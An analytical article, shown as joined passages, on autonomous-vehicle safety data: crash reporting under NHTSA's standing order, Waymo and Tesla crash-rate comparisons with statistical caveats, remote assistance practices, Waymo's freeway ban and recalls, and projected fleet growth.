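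There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Speeding, alcohol and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and simulations of past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that only software would make.

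If Waymo's fatal crash rate is really half the human rate, Waymo would need to drive roughly 700 million miles to show this with the usual level of confidence. At its estimated pace of 4.6 million miles a week, it would reach that mileage around spring 2028.

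## Can crash records rank one developer against another?

Crash records can't yet rank one developer against another, though Waymo and Tesla now publish enough mileage for a rough comparison. Through September 2026, Tesla's driverless cars had about one reported crash for every 80,000 miles, while Waymo's have probably had one for every 110,000 to 170,000. Most of Tesla's crashes were minor, and Tesla has had too few injury crashes to show which company's cars are safer.

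### What companies must report

The current version of the federal crash-reporting order is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It defines a crash as any impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be "involved" without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide. For systems at Level 3 and above, there are two deadlines:

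- **Within five days:** crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or leave a vehicle needing a tow.
- **By the 15th of the next month:** other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage. Crashes with less damage count only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something.

A company that doesn't report can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

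Before June 2025, crash reporting had no $1,000 threshold. A car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If a company reported fewer crashes after the change, its cars may therefore not have been driving any better.

The threshold also affects companies differently. If a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and breaks a lidar sensor, the damage may well exceed $1,000. The same bump might only scratch a Tesla, which has no lidar, in which case Tesla wouldn't have to report it.

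The order covers any crash in which the automated system was on during the 30 seconds before impact, even if a person had since taken over. In September 2026 a Waymo test driver in New Orleans switched to manual control and hit a fire hydrant, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, and Waymo had to report it. The order also applies regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a speeding SUV that hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver was seriously hurt, so Waymo's record includes a serious crash that its car could hardly have prevented.

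### Crash totals without miles

Of the 159 police-reportable crashes that IIHS found from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 89, Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and all other companies had 10. Ranking companies by these totals would put Waymo last, but Waymo drove far more miles. Ten crashes in 20 million miles would be a much better record than ten in 500,000. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its own mileage.

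Crash totals for driver-assistance systems also depend on how carmakers learn of crashes. NHTSA warns that some learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others get data from the car almost at once. A carmaker whose cars send back crash data, such as Tesla, will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if their systems are equally safe.

Tesla carried no robotaxi passengers during the years that IIHS studied, but it now publishes its driverless mileage often enough for outsiders to estimate a crash rate. The figures come from Tesla itself and don't show what kinds of road its cars used. Zoox and most other developers still don't publish comparable national mileage.

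### Tesla's first eight months in Austin

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in about eight months, all with safety monitors on board (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 paid miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles (Grzelewski, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, 2026).

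Fortune concluded that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers by the company's own figures, and that the gap was even wider by NHTSA's. A common version of the NHTSA comparison uses one police-reported human crash per 500,000 miles, which puts Tesla's crash rate at nearly nine times the human rate.

That comparison mixes two definitions of a crash. Tesla's reports include a car that touched an electrical pole at 1 mph and another that hit a kerb at 2 mph while reversing into a parking space. Drivers often have such minor collisions without calling the police. The 500,000-mile figure is also too high for Austin's city streets, where human drivers had one police-reported crash every 287,000 miles in the IIHS study.

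A fairer comparison uses the same definition for everyone:

| | Crashes reported to NHTSA, per million miles | Crashes a person would probably report to police, per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla in Austin, with monitors | 17.5 | About 4 (estimate) |
| Waymo, driverless | 6 to 9 (estimate) | 1.3 |
| Human drivers in Austin | – | 3.5 |

The estimate for Tesla in the last column assumes that a person would have reported 22% of its 14 crashes, or about three. That is the share Teoh and colleagues found across all companies. Tesla's descriptions of the crashes suggest about the same number, since the ones a person would most likely have reported are two with injuries and one with a city bus.

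Waymo's range in the first column comes from two calculations. The lower figure assumes that the 64 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars were also 22% of the total, which gives about 290 crashes in 50 million miles, or six per million. The higher figure, nine per million, comes from dividing the more than 2,700 crash reports that Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, counted for Waymo and Zoox since 2021 by Waymo's roughly 300 million driverless miles. That is probably too high, because the count also includes Zoox's crashes and those with a safety driver.

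On this evidence, Tesla's supervised robotaxis crashed about as often as human drivers in Austin and two or three times as often as Waymo's driverless cars. But Tesla had only three police-reportable crashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles. The mileage is also uncertain, because "paid miles" may leave out driving without a customer. If that driving made up 40% of the total, the cars drove about 1.3 million miles and both of Tesla's rates fall by 40%.

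Other parts of the comparison favour Tesla. Its monitors may have prevented some crashes, while Waymo's cars had nobody on board to do so. Waymo also drove many of its miles under the old rule, which required it to report even the slightest damage.

### What Tesla redacted

The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. For nearly a year Tesla was the only company to redact every description of its robotaxi crashes. It argued that publishing them would cause it financial harm.

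In May 2026 Tesla reversed this and released descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 through March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Electrek concluded that the automated system wasn't to blame for most of them, which is only narrowly true. Another road user ran into the Tesla in eight crashes, and a dog ran into it in one. In the other eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a trailer hitch or a metal chain across a parking-lot entrance. A remote employee was driving in two of those eight.

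The descriptions matter because the rest of the form can mislead. Tesla wrote in its description of a June 2026 crash that an SUV reversed into a Tesla that had stopped behind it, but elsewhere on the form it listed its own car as "backing". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out the contradiction. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, and in two of them only the description revealed it.

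Tesla doesn't seem to have gone back to redacting its robotaxi crash reports, since descriptions from as late as September 2026 are public. It still redacts reports about the driver-assistance systems in customers' cars. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted its report of a crash that killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described more deaths and the same difficulty in learning what had happened. Outsiders can therefore study Tesla's robotaxi crashes in some detail, but not the far more numerous crashes of its customers.

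### Tesla's crashes with nobody at the wheel

Tesla's robotaxis had 43 reported crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, according to Motorhead. Safety monitors were on board for 19, and the other 24 were driverless. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage through September at nearly 2 million, so it had about 12 driverless crashes per million miles. That is above Waymo's estimated six to nine, but with so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be as low as eight.

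Motorhead argues that the crashes have increased faster than the miles. The mileage in the table below is an estimate based on Tesla's announced totals and assumes that its cars drove at a steady pace between late July and early September.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Estimated driverless miles | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through July | 9 | 500,000 | 18 |
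| August | 9 | 450,000 | 20 |
| September | 6 | 1 million | 6 |

The rate barely changed in August, and in September it fell by more than two-thirds. If the rate had stayed the same throughout, September would be expected to have about 12 of the 24 crashes, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 1%. Late reports could still raise September's count, but so far the figures don't support the claim that Tesla's driverless cars are getting worse.

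Tesla's Cybercabs had eight reported crashes by mid-November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved test versions with a steering wheel and a person supervising. Those four shouldn't count towards a driverless crash rate, because Tesla's driverless mileage excludes supervised driving.

On its July earnings call, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles, as Compton reported. It didn't define "notable", and Elluswamy, its AI chief, added that any reports had been of others hitting its stationary cars, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*. His account doesn't fit Tesla's own report of a trivial crash in Houston in May, when a remote employee drove a robotaxi into a tree stump at 2 mph.

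Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, listed no injuries and no airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles, according to DoNews. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance. But in September Tesla had told NHTSA about a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at 29 mph, after which a passenger allegedly sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the incident as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla may not consider hitting a pothole a crash, or may count only confirmed injuries. Waymo's published figures include crashes with alleged injuries, so Tesla's zero isn't comparable with them.

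### How much a clean record proves

A fleet can go a long way without a serious crash through luck alone. To find out how likely that is, first calculate how many crashes a human-level driver would have over the same distance:

expected number = human crash rate × miles driven

chance of none = e^(−expected number)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the distance into many tiny stretches, each with a small chance of a crash, and multiplying the chances of getting through each one safely.

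Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Over Tesla's 380,000 miles, a human-level driver would average about 1.2 injury crashes and have a 29% chance of having none. Live in the Future used an older benchmark of 2.78 and got a 35% chance. With either figure, Tesla's claim in July was very weak evidence that its cars were safer than people.

If a fleet has no crashes of some kind in n miles, its true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/n. This shortcut, called the "rule of three", follows from the formula above because e^(−3) is about 5%, the usual cutoff for calling a result unlikely to be luck. A fleet with zero injury crashes in 380,000 miles could plausibly have a true rate as high as 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark.

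Proving anything about a rarer type of crash takes more miles. The third row below uses a human rate of 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, slightly under Waymo's overall benchmark of 0.21. The last row uses the fatal crash rate from the IIHS study.

| Type of crash | Miles with none | Human rate per million miles | Expected number | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest plausible rate per million |
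| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury | 380,000 | 3.25 | 1.2 | 29% | 7.9 |
| Injury | 1 million | 3.25 | 3.25 | 4% | 3.0 |
| Serious injury | 10 million | 0.17 | 1.7 | 18% | 0.3 |
| Fatal | 10 million | 0.022 | 0.22 | 80% | 0.3 |

So even if Tesla drove its first 10 million driverless miles without a serious injury, that wouldn't rule out that it is as dangerous as human drivers, because a fleet that dangerous would do as well nearly one time in five. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious injury to rule out the human rate of 0.17 per million miles. Waymo had three such crashes in 271 million miles, so Tesla would need about 270 million miles without one to show that it matches Waymo.

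Injury crashes are common enough to be more informative already. At the Austin benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 6.5 injury crashes in the nearly 2 million driverless miles that Tesla drove through September. Motorhead mentions one, and a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have only about a 1% chance of having one or none. Tesla's driverless cars therefore seem to injure people less often than human drivers, at least on the kind of streets Waymo's benchmark covers.

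That condition matters because Waymo adjusted the benchmark to fit the busy districts where its cars drive. Tesla's areas in several newer cities were quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre, according to Live in the Future. If human drivers on Tesla's streets had half as many injury crashes, the expected number would be about 3.3, and the chance of one or none would rise to 16%.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is harder still, because Tesla's record is consistent with its cars being as safe as Waymo's or considerably less safe. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so its cars would have about 1.3 in 2 million miles. A fleet with twice that rate would still have a 25% chance of having one or none over the same distance. Tesla reports driving 3.1 million miles without an airbag crash, but a fleet with Waymo's airbag crash rate would have a 41% chance of doing the same.

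This could change soon. If Tesla's true injury rate were twice Waymo's, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference after about 14 million driverless Tesla miles. At its early December pace, Tesla will reach that distance before the end of 2026, though NHTSA will publish the crash reports later.

These calculations assume that crashes happen independently and that the risk per mile stays constant. Neither is quite true of a robotaxi fleet, because all its cars run much the same software. A faulty update could cause several crashes in a week, and an update that improves safety could make last year's record a poor guide to current risk. Companies also choose when to announce a clean record, and are unlikely to do so just after a bad crash. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than calculated.

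### What a fair ranking would need

To rank developers by their crash records, NHTSA would above all have to collect monthly mileage from every company along with the crash reports. Each company would need to separate driverless miles from supervised ones and break both down by city and type of road. California's new mileage reports cover only driving in the state, and Tesla's service there doesn't yet have to file them.

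Researchers would also need to know whether the software, a remote employee or someone in the car was driving at impact, and which software version the car was running. Companies should have to update their reports when an injury turns out to be more or less serious than it first seemed. Currently they must do so only if they learn of the change, and they don't have to look for it.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their method of reading every crash description can't keep up with growing fleets. Insurers could help, since they already investigate who caused a crash and what it cost, but they lack enough data. NAMIC, a trade group of US insurers, wants figures on how often automated cars crash, how severely and why, and what repairs cost, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

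Airbag crashes per million driverless miles would be the best measure to start with. An airbag deployment is unambiguous, regardless of what the car's sensors cost or whether anyone calls the police. NHTSA already collects reports of these crashes from every developer, so it would only need to ask for each developer's driverless miles.

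## What do miles and crash counts leave out?

Mileage totals leave out how much help the cars get from remote staff, and crash counts leave out failures that don't cause a collision. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 206 miles. From October 1 to November 9, Waymo recorded 11 incidents of its cars entering closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

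### What happens when a Waymo car asks for help

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, cites a 2023 industry guide that limits remote assistance to information and suggestions and rules out remote driving. Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven developers about their remote staff on February 3, 2026. Waymo's reply describes its own process, which goes roughly like this:

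1. The software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The request goes to a free agent with the right training for it. Agents don't watch particular cars while they wait.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Usually it finds an answer before the agent gives one.
4. If it doesn't, the agent answers a question or suggests a path.
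5. The software checks the suggestion against its surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to cross its path.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

The exchange takes seconds. A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing.

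In remote driving, by contrast, a person watches video from the car and steers and brakes it from afar. Delay is much more dangerous here. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the driver's command takes another quarter of a second to get back. Even if the driver reacts instantly, a car moving at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres before the command arrives. A suggestion to go around a parked van can arrive half a second late without harm, as long as the car checks that the way is still clear.

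Tesla said in its reply that its staff can remotely take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, as a last resort for getting it out of a bad position. Waymo has a much more limited tool, which moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### What the companies told Markey

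The table combines the companies' replies with their later answers to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

| Company | Remote staff | Location | Can they drive the car? | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty at a time | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
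| Tesla | Not disclosed | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | United States | No | 200 |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Las Vegas | No | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

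Only Waymo gave enough information to calculate a ratio of cars to staff. It had about 3,000 cars in February, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so each of the 70 agents on duty covered about 43. Filling those posts day and night takes roughly 300 full-time employees. These figures exclude the fleet's mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews.

Waymo is also the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed this at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent the letters, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of its remote agents work in the Philippines. They need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognize, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. Waymo keeps the most complex emergency work in the United States.

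Markey's office objects to both the agents' distance and their foreign licences. The distance seems less of a problem, because working from the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second, round trip, to an exchange that already takes several seconds, and the car doesn't depend on the agent to avoid a collision. Knowledge of local rules matters more, because an agent who misunderstands a road sign or a school bus's signals can give the car a wrong answer.

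### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" to its software's performance, because the car resolves most of them itself. May Mobility said companies' figures aren't comparable. Both arguments have some merit, since a cautious car may ask for help it doesn't need. But Waymo could have published only the number of requests where an agent's answer changed what the car did. It withheld that number too, as a trade secret.

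Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help or just a different kind.

California's records partly fill the gap for Waymo. The 161,824 stops in the third quarter work out to 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. Waymo told Markey that its cars were making fewer requests per mile over time, but the number of stops per mile was the same in the second and third quarters.

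There are probably far more requests than stops. In February Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent on duty each hour. At California's rate, each agent would handle fewer than two stops an hour, which is very little work for a full-time employee. Some agents must be there to cover busy periods, but many requests are presumably too brief to count as stops. Agents also do simple checks, such as whether a car is clean.

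Driverless mileage doesn't measure how much remote help a fleet needs, because the software keeps driving while it gets advice. At China's minimum of one remote operator for every three cars, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, but its mileage would have been the same. Even a short stretch that a Tesla employee drives remotely could count as driverless, since nobody in the car can take over.

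The difference affects a company's costs and how quickly it can grow. Zoox acknowledged this limit in its reply, saying it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

In 2025 the German certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, visiting one of its centres, and confirmed that its practices followed the industry guide, including the rule against remote driving. The audit supports Waymo's description of what its agents do, but not any claim about how often they do it.

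### The freeway ban

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving in May and recalled the affected cars in June. It told ABC7 Los Angeles that it had "identified an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The cars began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

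The problem soon came back:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 1 to November 6 | Waymo records eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 9 | Waymo records three more closed-lane incidents |
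| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| November 17 | The order becomes public and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

The incident totals come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and most of the rest comes from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them, usually to clear the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A video of the encounter spread widely before the ban became public.

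The DMV gave the construction zones as its main reason. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that Waymo's cars had entered zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. He also said the new incidents came after restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents on May 18. That is the most damaging part of the case against Waymo, because the company had already had a chance to correct the fault.

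Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it called the episodes "largely isolated". But by the company's own count, they happened every three or four days on average. Eleven incidents without an injury wouldn't show that the risk is low, because the chance of injuring someone each time could still plausibly be as high as one in four. The real risk is probably much lower, but workers in a closed lane are often on foot, and a car on the freeway could easily kill one.

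The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the suspension as temporary. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Those five areas had roughly four-fifths of its cars in September, so the pause affected most of the fleet even though most of Waymo's cities never had freeway service.

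At the end of November Waymo's cars were still off the freeways and the company had no final fix, though rides on ordinary streets continued. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. KQED reports that the California order also covers testing, so some of that work may be in other states.

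### Five recalls in a year

When Waymo issues a recall, it reports a safety fault to NHTSA and usually corrects it by sending new software to the fleet, so the cars rarely come off the road. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, including two on the same day that each covered 4,488 vehicles.

| Filed | Fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | A car could pass a stopped school bus | New software |
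| May 2026 | A car could enter a flooded road | Limits on where cars drove, and new software |
| June 2026 | A car could enter a closed freeway construction zone | No freeway driving until new software was ready |
| November 2026 | A car could enter closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; no final fix by November 30 |
| November 2026 | A car could fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | New software, installed before Waymo filed the recall |

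Fox Business reported that the flood recall followed a single case in which a car didn't stop completely at a flooded section of a high-speed road.

These faults can be dangerous even when they don't cause a crash. They all occur when a bus's stop sign, a line of cones, a flood or an officer's raised hand temporarily changes the usual rules of the road. Waymo's crash record comes overwhelmingly from ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how well the cars handle such exceptions.

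### The school buses

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported about 20 similar cases and said they had continued after Waymo updated its software. Waymo replied that none of the cases had involved a collision.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, opened a separate investigation. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that one Waymo car had illegally passed a bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but answers neither question.

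This case shows a weakness in Waymo's account of remote assistance. The car's software makes the final decision, but that protects against collisions much better than against mistakes about the rules. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But if it asks for help because it can't tell whether a bus is stopping traffic, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

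### Power cuts and blocked emergency vehicles

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at the darkened junctions. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* defines a stoppage as a car stopping for at least two minutes and being unable to proceed without outside help.

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had 1,593 such stoppages in the affected area at the peak of the power cut. It said more than 96% ended with the car driving on "fully autonomously", and staff retrieved the other cars manually. But by the CPUC's definition, all of these cars needed outside help, so "fully autonomously" can only mean that nobody had to come and drive them away.

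If California's figures for remote-assistance stops use the same two-minute definition, Waymo's California fleet had about 1,760 stops on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The power cut caused nearly as many within hours in part of one city. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., sent cars back to their depots or parked them, and resumed most service the next day.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He said it is normal for a car to stop and request help in an uncertain situation, but too many cars did so at once for the support staff to cope. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is efficient on an ordinary day but becomes a weakness when every car in a district needs help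 at the same time.

The stopped cars also got in the way of emergency services. San Francisco told the CPUC that driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response three times, and that emergency dispatchers had faced long waits. The city admitted that its records were incomplete. At a CPUC conference in January, Waymo would not publicly say how many cars had stalled, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

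In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin. A delay like that can kill a patient, but however long it lasted, it wouldn't count as a crash in federal data or change Waymo's injury rate, because the car wasn't in a collision and didn't cause one.

Waymo now sometimes stops service before conditions become too difficult for its cars, as it did in the Bay Area during the storms of late November. This is probably the safer choice, but it means people can't rely on the service in bad weather. Crash rates don't reflect that either, since parked cars add no miles or crashes.

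### Weaker technology or more driving?

Waymo drives far more than its American rivals, so it would have more incidents even if its cars were better. Dividing the freeway incidents by miles driven accounts for the fleet's growth.

| | April to mid-May 2026 | October 1 to November 9, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-lane incidents | 13 | 11 |
| Time with freeway driving | About 7 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
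| Estimated miles a week, all roads | 3.9 million | 4.6 million |
| Estimated miles in the period | 27 million | 26 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The two rates are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. If Waymo was already driving 6 million miles a week in the autumn, the second rate falls to 0.32, but even that isn't clearly better than the first.

Freeway miles would be a much better basis for the comparison, but Waymo doesn't publish them. If a tenth of its driving was on freeways in both periods, the rates were about 4.8 and 4.2 per million freeway miles. But freeway access returned gradually after July. If only a twentieth of the autumn driving was on freeways, the second rate would double to 8.4, which would mean the cars had got worse.

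Waymo had 11 incidents instead of one or two partly because it drove so many miles. But mileage doesn't explain why the rate stayed roughly the same after a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. On this task, Waymo's technology was not good enough for the driving it was doing.

Waymo's driving in general, however, was improving only weeks before its cars drove into closed lanes. Its reported collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, according to Hubbard, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact however slight, and was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

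People also drive into roadworks, pass school buses illegally and block ambulances, but there is no human benchmark for these failures like the one for injury crashes, so it's hard to say how Waymo compares. A careless driver usually repeats only their own mistakes, whereas thousands of Waymo cars share the same software and can all make the same one. More cars can therefore make some problems worse even if each car drives as well as before. For example, hundreds of stalled robotaxis can block a city's junctions, where ten would only be a nuisance.

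### Have rivals had similar failures?

The closest parallel to Waymo's stoppage during the power cut is Apollo Go's mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026. Apollo Go's was more dangerous because its cars stopped on fast roads and other drivers ran into them.

Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near junctions. This was another software fault that could be dangerous without causing a crash. Zoox's fleet was roughly a tenth the size of Waymo's at the time. Mexico Business News reports that San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases in the months before August 2023 in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic. Cruise was also running driverless cars in the city during that period.

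Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss, and Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. But a developer that still has employees in its cars rarely leaves a car stranded in front of an ambulance, because the employee can drive it away.

Tesla's remote employees have crashed several of its robotaxis at low speed, which Waymo avoids by not letting its remote staff drive. Whether Tesla's cars also enter closed lanes is unknown. If they did so at Waymo's autumn rate and used freeways as much as Waymo's cars did, they would enter closed lanes about four times in 10 million driverless miles. Tesla doesn't have to report an incident to NHTSA's crash database if it causes no damage or injury, so the public would probably find out only from a bystander's video, a recall or a federal investigation.

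## How long might Waymo's lead last?

If Waymo and Tesla kept growing as they did in the autumn of 2026, Tesla would match Waymo's weekly driverless miles by early February 2027. That probably won't happen, because much of Tesla's recent growth came from steps it can take only once. But Tesla already builds Cybercabs faster than it can put them into service, so it could still catch up before the end of 2027 even if its growth slowed considerably.

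### The projection

| | Earlier miles per week | Later miles per week | Time between | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 0.56 million (mid-October) | 1.61 million (early December) | 6.4 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| Waymo | 3.9 million (April to June average) | 6 million (late November) | 27 weeks | 44 weeks |

The time until Tesla draws level depends on the size of the gap and on the difference between the two growth rates:

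weeks to draw level = log₂(6 ÷ 1.61) ÷ (1/4.2 − 1/44) ≈ 9

Tesla's mileage must double 1.9 times to reach Waymo's present figure. Tesla completes about 0.24 of a doubling each week and Waymo about 0.02, so Tesla gains about 0.22 of a doubling a week.

Waymo's 6 million is second-hand and may be too high, but that hardly matters here. Starting from the better-supported estimate of 4.6 million a week in the third quarter, and letting Waymo keep growing at 18% a quarter, gives an answer of about eight weeks. The assumption about Tesla matters far more:

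| If Tesla's weekly miles double every | Tesla draws level in |
| --- | --- |
| 4.2 weeks | February 2027 |
| 8 weeks | April 2027 |
| 13 weeks | August 2027 |
| 26 weeks | Spring 2029 |
| 44 weeks or more | Never |

If each company's weekly mileage instead grows by a fixed number of miles each week, rather than a fixed percentage, Tesla would match Waymo's weekly mileage in about 50 weeks, in November 2027. Tesla's weekly mileage has lately risen by about 164,000 miles each week, and Waymo's by about 77,000.

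Tesla's robotaxi miles can't keep doubling every four weeks for long. After a year at that rate, its robotaxis would be driving 8.6 billion miles a week, about one in every seven miles driven in the United States. Waymo's growth has slowed over time. After May 2024, its weekly paid rides doubled in three months, but the next doubling took six months and the one after that took a year.

If Tesla does pass Waymo in February, outsiders won't be able to confirm it until Waymo's first-quarter mileage appears, around the end of June.

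### Why Tesla's recent pace is a poor guide

If each car drives 177 miles a day, Tesla needed about 850 more cars to go from 0.56 million to 1.61 million miles a week. To catch Waymo in early February, it would need to add about 4,300 more in nine weeks, or nearly four times as many each week as it has been adding.

Some of the growth also came from a backlog of Cybercabs. In *Musk says Tesla Cybercab ramp will reach higher output later*, Rhodes (2026) described the cars coming off the production line in July while Tesla was still validating their software. When they entered public service in September, Tesla could add months of production to its fleet at once. Removing the safety monitors gave a similar one-time increase, since previously supervised miles became driverless without any new cars.

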